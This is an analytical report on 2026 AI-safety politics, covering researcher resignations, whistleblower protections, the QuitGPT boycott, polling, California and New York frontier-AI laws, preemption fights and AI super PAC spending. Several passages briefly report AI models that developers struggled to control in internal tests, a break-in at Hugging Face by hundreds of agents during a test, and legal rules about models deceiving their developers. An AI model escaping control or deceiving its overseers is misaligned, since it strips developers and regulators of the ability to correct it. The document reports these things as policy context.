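Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had signed the July letter, resigned on September 8. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

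Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before any would have vested, he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owned a stake in OpenAI. Losing the shares makes it harder to accuse him of promoting Anthropic, but it does not make his predictions more accurate. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His complaint was about where the AI race was heading, so it gave regulators and journalists no specific misconduct to investigate.

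Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for aligning AI far more capable than people. Neither company had an official comment ready when the Associated Press asked.

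Days later, Amodei called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether the company kept its safety promises and report incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons other than Coxon for his change of mind: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had alarmed him. A plan like this probably also took longer than a few days to prepare. Coxon may still have affected its timing or made it harder for Amodei to offer less.

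David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an Atlantic essay on October 3, after three and a half years at the company. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

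Robinson's criticism was more specific than Coxon's. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted standards closer to those of a nuclear plant, where operators cannot learn by having accidents. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

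OpenAI had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. That decision was already public by September 29, so Robinson's essay did not cause it, although he and others may have argued for it internally. The essay itself does not appear to have changed OpenAI's launch process.

Other safety researchers had resigned earlier in the year with less effect. At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, warned that the world was "in peril."

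### Leaks about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts given in November by more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that leaders would choose profit over safety.

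OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe," that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed work on a recent model to improve security. Both replies described steps the companies had already taken or might take, so the article has so far mainly informed the public.

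Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot judge how much each one knew. But two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one, and neither company denied in its reply that such models exist. The report also described a possible future in which the companies keep their strongest models for internal use. Outsiders would then depend even more on employees.

### What keeps employees quiet

Many employees are paid partly in stock, so a warning that hurts the company also hurts their savings. Coxon was unusual because he left so early. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2022 might hold shares worth millions of dollars, and could lose far more than a salary if customers or investors believed the warning. Stock market listings may eventually weaken this incentive, because employees who have sold their shares and invested the money elsewhere have less reason to protect the company.

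The other restraint on employees is confidentiality. In 2024, OpenAI released former staff from promises never to criticize it, but employees still generally promise to protect confidential information. Bot Mutiny cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers over an alleged leak. A company has legitimate secrets, including some that would help criminals misuse its models. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs may also keep quiet about things the public ought to know.

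Robinson and Coxon could describe a culture or a race without revealing secrets. A warning about a particular test would be more useful to outsiders, but it would expose the person giving the warning to much greater legal risk.

### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. In a 2024 letter, former OpenAI employees complained that these laws didn't protect people who warned about many of the dangers of AI, because no law yet addressed those dangers. They also said that companies had retaliated against people who spoke up. The Verge covered the letter in *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

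A California law that took effect in January 2026 partly fills this gap. It bars frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, which roughly means an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These employees can report the danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

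The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Robinson might have qualified, but Coxon, who worked on training models, probably would not have. Neither a post on X nor an essay in The Atlantic counts as a protected report. New York's general labor law covers more workers, since anyone may tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

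Federal securities law also protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, and someone whose tip leads to large penalties can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. An employee who discovered that Anthropic or SpaceX had lied to investors about a safety failure could use this law. It would not help much if the company had told investors the truth and the model was still dangerous.

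Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with members of both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of serious AI dangers even if the company had broken no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the new Congress takes office in January.

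### Should worried employees leave?

Yoshua Bengio (2026), a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He conceded that insiders have more information and resources than the public, but he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with a company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has an interest in the outcome because he wants to recruit these employees to his nonprofit, LawZero, which builds AI designed to be safe, though this also means he can offer them jobs.

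Employees usually justify staying by arguing that someone less careful would replace them. Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped by this reasoning, because the work will continue without them if they leave, and they may contribute to enormous harm if they stay. The argument is weaker for the most experienced people, since few others can do their jobs, and stronger for those whose job is to catch problems that their successors might miss.

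A resignation also ends an employee's influence inside the company. The public heard Coxon's warning for a few weeks, but he can no longer object in a meeting. If the most worried people leave one at a time, the remaining staff may become less likely to resist a dangerous decision. Employees would have more bargaining power if many of them threatened to leave together unless the company met a specific demand. Benton chose a middle course, since METR evaluates the companies from outside, and an evaluator with real access can keep asking questions after press coverage ends.

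### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Customers organized their biggest protest at the end of February 2026, after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on military use and OpenAI quickly signed its own contract. A campaign called QuitGPT told people to stop using ChatGPT.

Many people switched to a competitor, or at least tried one. US downloads of Claude roughly doubled in two days, rising 37% on Friday, February 27, and another 51% on Saturday, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. On Saturday they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Similarweb, which tracks internet use, said Claude's downloads that week were about 20 times their January level but warned that the dispute might not be the only cause (Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*).

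ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% on Saturday, but they had risen 14% on Friday, so Saturday's total was only about 1% below Thursday's. Uninstalls rose 295% in a day, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. That is about four times the previous day's number, but without that number, the total is unknown.

On March 2, Altman said OpenAI would amend the contract to bar the deliberate use of its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. Employees were unhappy as well as customers, so the change can't be credited to the boycott alone. He also kept the contract, which left most of what the protesters objected to in place. Still, this is the clearest case in 2026 of public pressure changing what an AI company did.

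QuitGPT's supporters demonstrated outside OpenAI's headquarters the next day, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Other protests at AI companies have had little visible effect. In September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices for about a month to demand that it stop building frontier AI, but Anthropic did not stop. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home, but there is no evidence that this or any other violence against AI executives changed a company's conduct.

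### What a boycott costs

QuitGPT first claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, and later that about 2.5 million had pledged to leave ChatGPT (Outlook Business' *'Cancel ChatGPT' Movement*). The earlier figure included people who only shared a message or registered on the website. Around the same time, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million paying subscribers. Even if everyone who pledged had left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3% of its weekly users.

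Subscribers matter more to revenue. If all 2.5 million had been paying $20 a month, which is very unlikely, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or about 3% of the $20 billion annual rate its revenue had reached by the end of 2025. But Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) puts the Pentagon contract at $200 million. OpenAI would lose that much if about 830,000 subscribers stayed away for a year. A boycott can therefore cost OpenAI more than one unpopular contract is worth without threatening the company.

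It is unclear how long the effect lasted. Claude still topped Apple's US app store on Monday, March 2, but most published download figures cover only a few days. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. Morning Consult's April figures showed no collapse in trust in OpenAI.

Consumers also have little direct influence over sales to businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue. A company that has built its software around one model must test a replacement before switching, and its employees generally use whichever model it buys.

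Switching chatbots works best when one company behaves noticeably worse than another. QuitGPT recommended small privacy-focused services along with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to Euronews (2026). Six months later, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of the same recklessness. Someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast cannot express that by choosing a different chatbot, and giving up AI altogether may put them at a disadvantage at work or school.

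*Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, by Just Capital, reports on an online survey of 1,000 adults in August. Among people who used AI every day, 78% supported pausing or slowing its development to allow more careful evaluation of each model, compared with 72% of all adults. Executives who treat growing sales as a sign of public approval are therefore probably misreading their customers.

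## Has public concern led to new laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI companies, but Congress has not. Polls suggest that most Americans want more regulation than this. California and New York both enacted weaker rules than their sponsors first proposed, and it is hard to prove that public opinion produced either law. Opinion may have mattered more in Congress, where attempts to stop states from regulating AI have repeatedly failed.

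### What people say they want

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research. Those who wanted more included 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans, and 57% of people who said they love AI.

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports similar results from a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults that month. Seventy-six percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough was already 69% in April 2025 and rose to 74% in March 2026.

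Americans agree less about how far companies should slow down. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, more than three-quarters wanted some restraint, but fewer than a third chose a halt until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

In the September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and roughly as many wanted AI kept under human control. About half rated promoting innovation as that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

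Many other polls on regulation come from groups that campaign for it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative the institute offered. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It* collects dozens of polls and names who commissioned each. Navigator, a progressive group, also publishes advice on political messaging. Such groups choose the questions and can leave out results that don't help them. Their main finding is probably right, since Quinnipiac and the University of Southern California found much the same, but their exact percentages deserve less weight.

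### When a question mentions a cost

Support for regulation falls a little when pollsters mention a drawback. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of adults thought it was important to set guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. When people had to choose, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% did the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

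In a Gallup poll collected by Public Citizen, 97% of adults agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, and 80% wanted to maintain such rules even if AI developed more slowly. But 79% also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people evidently want both safety rules and an American lead in AI.

A large majority can favor caution on AI even when the survey question mentions China. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten registered voters favored careful development and two in ten favored moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Rutgers University survey, whose participants were volunteers, a smaller majority (59%) wanted strict regulation, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

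Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so slower development isn't much of a downside to them. Pollsters rarely mention downsides that people would notice themselves, such as a more expensive chatbot, a smaller retirement account or a local employer that moves away.

Two groups polled Californians about the same bill in 2024 and got very different results, partly because a bill's description can affect support for it. The AI Policy Institute found clear majorities in favor. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that it would create a new state agency and could expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. After hearing this, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The Chamber's wording was unfair, since the bill applied only to very expensive models. But voters also hear unfair descriptions during political campaigns,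 so support for a particular law may be much less secure than support for regulation in general.

### Whose preferences become policy?

Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects what governments do. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded which powerful interest groups took a side, then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

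Middle-income people's views had almost no detectable effect on policy after controlling for the views of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people favored it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. The political system also resists change of any kind. Even proposals that 80% of the public supported became policy less than half the time.

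Critics point out that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time. People with high incomes trust AI companies more, but there is little sign that most of them oppose safety rules. Gilens and Page's findings therefore suggest that AI laws depend mainly on organized interests, such as technology companies.

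Pepper Culpepper, who also led the experiments on corporate scandals, offers a different explanation in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied disputes over corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, and argues that business usually wins when an issue is technical and few voters follow it. Politicians then rely on companies' expertise and often let informal working groups write the rules. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians worry more about voters, and companies' expertise and private access influence them less.

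If Culpepper is right, AI laws should become tougher as more voters treat AI as a priority. If organized interests matter most, laws should pass mainly when enough companies accept their terms.

### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

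Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the screen actors' union supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta, many technology investors and eight of California's members of Congress opposed it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls the members' intervention unusual. To win over critics, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for such changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

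California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, even though polls showed majority support. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection is reasonable, but a governor who mainly wanted to please technology companies could have given it too. Most of the industry opposed the bill and few voters were following it, and either fact could explain the veto.

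### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

In 2025, large technology companies tried to get Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In May, the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

Supporters of the moratorium argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, along with unions, children's groups and Dario Amodei. A May poll for Common Sense Media, one of the children's groups, found that nearly three in five likely voters were against it, including half of Republicans, according to Public Citizen's collection. Eighty-one percent thought Congress should not stop states from protecting children's safety and privacy online.

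Senators were less firmly opposed to preemption than the lopsided vote suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main Senate sponsor. She withdrew her support shortly before the vote, partly because she feared the compromise would not protect children. By then the moratorium had little chance of surviving, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

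Public concern about children probably made the moratorium harder to defend. But senators also heard from governors and attorneys general who wanted to keep their own powers, and the evidence does not show how much each influence mattered. The vote fits poorly with Culpepper's theory, because business lost even though few Americans treated AI as a priority. Navigator found that December that only 7% put it among their top five issues. Organized opposition seems to explain the result better.

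### What California and New York require

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener used their advice to expand another bill, SB 53, to require transparency from the largest AI companies, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it that September.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules might soon be useless, but waiting for certainty could leave people in danger. The law therefore lets companies decide how to manage their risks but requires them to disclose what they do. Officials can then check companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

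New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had written a tougher bill than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after they agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to the California law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
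| Companies with the most duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the company's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Broadly the same |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Broadly the same |
| Must report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
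| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A safety framework explains how a company will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, the company must follow its framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of the dangers from models it uses internally. These summaries matter because companies may keep their most powerful models for their own use.

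Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If it releases a model without doing the test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. He would have a much harder case if the company had promised a weaker test and carried it out. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Critics accuse OpenAI of doing this when it dropped its older commitment to stop developing critically dangerous models from its newer document.

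The laws require almost nothing of chief executives personally. The company pays any penalty, and neither law lets a judge remove its leader. A $1 million penalty would equal about 26 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the rate it was earning by the end of 2025. Damage to a company's reputation would probably cost it more. But California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, so the public may never learn which company reported a problem.

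### How lobbying changed the state laws

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's SB 53 lost some of its safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. Late amendments also protected fewer employees who report dangers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the legislature passed it.

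In New York, Hochul's amendments removed a rule against releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gained an office to oversee AI companies.

Public opinion does not explain these changes, since Americans strongly support independent checks on AI companies and California removed the audits anyway. The removal fits the view that organized interests decide what a law contains, although the industry was not united and did not get everything it wanted. Public concern may still have encouraged legislators to try again after the SB 1047 veto, but nobody can know whether they would have done so without it.

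Newsom's working group also fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, in which a few experts settle technical questions before most voters notice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's leaders, now works at Anthropic. That does not show he gave biased advice, but few people understand frontier AI well, and many of them work for AI companies at some point.

A weaker law may also be better than a stronger one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is strongest if legislators use what they learn to strengthen the rules, which they could now do. Illinois has already passed its own law on safety frameworks and incident reports.

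### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have fined any company under SB 53. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards did not apply to that model. The Midas Project could not sue because only the attorney general can enforce these rules.

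The law's first major test was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is generally reportable only if someone is killed or injured. A model's deception of its developer can also be reportable, but not if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. The break-in happened during a test, and nobody appears to have been hurt.

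Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. Its definition of an incident included some cases of a model acting on its own and increasing the risk of catastrophe, so it might have covered the break-in, although a bill written in 2024 could not have anticipated every detail. Excluding an attack by hundreds of agents is a serious weakness in a law meant to warn officials about dangerous AI.

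Besides investigating the break-in, Attorney General Rob Bonta has been monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law more generally, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But his November suit against OpenAI relies on laws much older than SB 53, which has so far led to more documents than penalties.

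### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal law overrides the state AI safety laws. Congress can override state law by passing a statute, but a president cannot do so by order alone, and an agency can do so only with authority from Congress.

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time by seeking to include it in the annual defense bill. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the idea, 57% of voters opposed this and 19% supported it, according to Public Citizen. Among Trump voters, 43% were opposed and 25% were in favor. Congressional leaders left preemption out of the bill. Preemption was later the least popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey. Opponents paid for most of these polls, and many respondents had probably never thought about the subject, but there is no good evidence of public demand for preemption.

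President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. New York still enacted the RAISE Act days later. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that existing federal law already overrides some state AI rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

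Federal pressure may still affect what states do. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. Colorado's governor and many businesses had wanted changes to the law since it passed, so the suits may only have sped up a revision that was already likely.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading companies twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours and unions and consumer advocates objected. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of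 advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The two representatives and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report safety incidents and assess catastrophic risks. In return, states could not impose new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, the main subjects of the California and New York laws. States could still enforce laws that apply to businesses generally, including consumer protection laws like the one Bonta is using against OpenAI.

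On November 19 Trahan proposed a different approach called floor preemption, in which federal rules would set a minimum. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline because it is stricter. A state with a 30-day deadline would have to follow the federal rule. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which is the main complaint of people who want preemption. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law that is stricter in one way and looser in another is more protective overall.

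The shift from a freeze to a floor is the best evidence so far for Culpepper's theory. According to Navigator, the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 11% in August to 21% in October. But Obernolte and Trahan had already narrowed their bill in July, and Democrats had won control of the next Congress by the time Trahan made her proposal. AI also remained far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61% chose. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

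### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a much stronger law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that show certain early signs of it. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI people already use.

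Polls give mixed support to such a ban. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found in October 2025 that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe, according to Public Citizen. Only 30% chose a halt in Quinnipiac's poll, which also let people say that companies should slow down. Some of the institute's 64% would probably have chosen that answer if it had been offered. People who want a temporary halt may not support a permanent ban.

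The bill appeared during a month of alarming warnings from AI researchers and executives, so its timing does not show that sponsors were responding to voters. It was also in Congress too briefly for anyone to see how lobbying might affect it. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Supporters could claim public backing more credibly if pollsters asked about that proposal directly and told people what they might give up.

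## Did concern about AI affect the 2026 elections?

Concern about AI helped decide dozens of local votes on data centers in November 2026, but it probably decided few races for Congress. Democrats won both the House and the Senate by wide margins, and voters told pollsters they cared most about the economy. People who run or invest in AI companies also put a lot of money into the campaign, on both sides of the argument over regulation.

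### Who spent money, and why

Most of this money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The first large network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. The network wants light regulation and a single federal law that would override the states' AI laws.

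*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that groups like this follow the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. Fairshake built a huge fund and spent it opposing candidates who favored rules the industry disliked and helping friendly candidates in both parties. A fund of that size can also influence legislators it never attacks, because they may drop a bill to avoid being attacked.

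Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and some of the company's researchers also contributed. Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge reports that the company does not allow the nonprofit to spend Anthropic's donation on elections. The donation may still free other donors' money for campaigns.

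Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make the industry's support a liability for candidates. Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI company employees and teachers' unions, said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic." Someone who wanted AI executives out of politics altogether had reason to dislike both large networks.

Published totals for this spending differ because they count different things. Gage's $72.3 million covers what AI-focused super PACs had reported spending for or against federal candidates by November 6. Groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million of it, and the industry's allies spent $27.9 million. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, a figure from technology writer Molly White's tracker.

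Totals of around $110 million do not measure how much AI-focused PACs spent on the elections. *Election results* (White) puts super PAC spending on the general election at $112 million, but this includes cryptocurrency groups and leaves out the primaries. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million by mid-August but had spent only $55.5 million of it on federal races.

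### The Alex Bores primary

AI groups spent more on the Democratic House primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, than on any other race. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Sledge calculates that the two large networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

Most of the $21.3 million in Sledge's total was spent in support of Bores. Stan reports that two networks with close ties to rival AI companies spent money on the race, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Those amounts add up to slightly more than Sledge's total, so the two counts probably include different groups or dates.

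Bores, a prominent author of AI legislation, lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but Democrats in the district had not chosen an opponent of regulation. The result doesn't show whether the group's attacks worked. Lasher might have won without them, and Bores might have done worse without $15 million in support.

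Bores told The Intercept, in comments quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), that all this money drew more attention to AI as a political issue. As a losing candidate, he has an obvious reason to say so, but Leading the Future's later caution gives the claim some support. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Sledge found that just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

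Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), which may mean its donors had doubts. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

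Other legislators could learn from the race that anyone who writes a strict AI law may face millions of dollars in attacks but may also get millions in help.

### How the groups' candidates did in November

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in states as Republican as Kansas and South Carolina. Gage's guide gives these results for the AI groups:

| Group | Aim | Results in November |
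|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Help Republicans who favor AI | Lost Senate races in Maine, Michigan and Iowa |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Its Democrats won House races in California, Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania; most of its Republicans lost |
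| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Make AI industry money a liability | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Some analysts consider this the only competitive race the network entered in the general election, while Gage counts three. The network's candidate did win in Florida's 25th District, where the Democrat Jared Moskowitz beat a Republican supported by Public First.

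Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. The groups could claim 11 defeats because both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans running in a terrible year for their party. Only the defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, cannot be explained by the Democratic wave.

### Why a winning record proves little

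A group can improve its record by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this worked for Fairshake. The group announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A politician who looked only at the 92% success rate would have badly overestimated what Fairshake's money could do.

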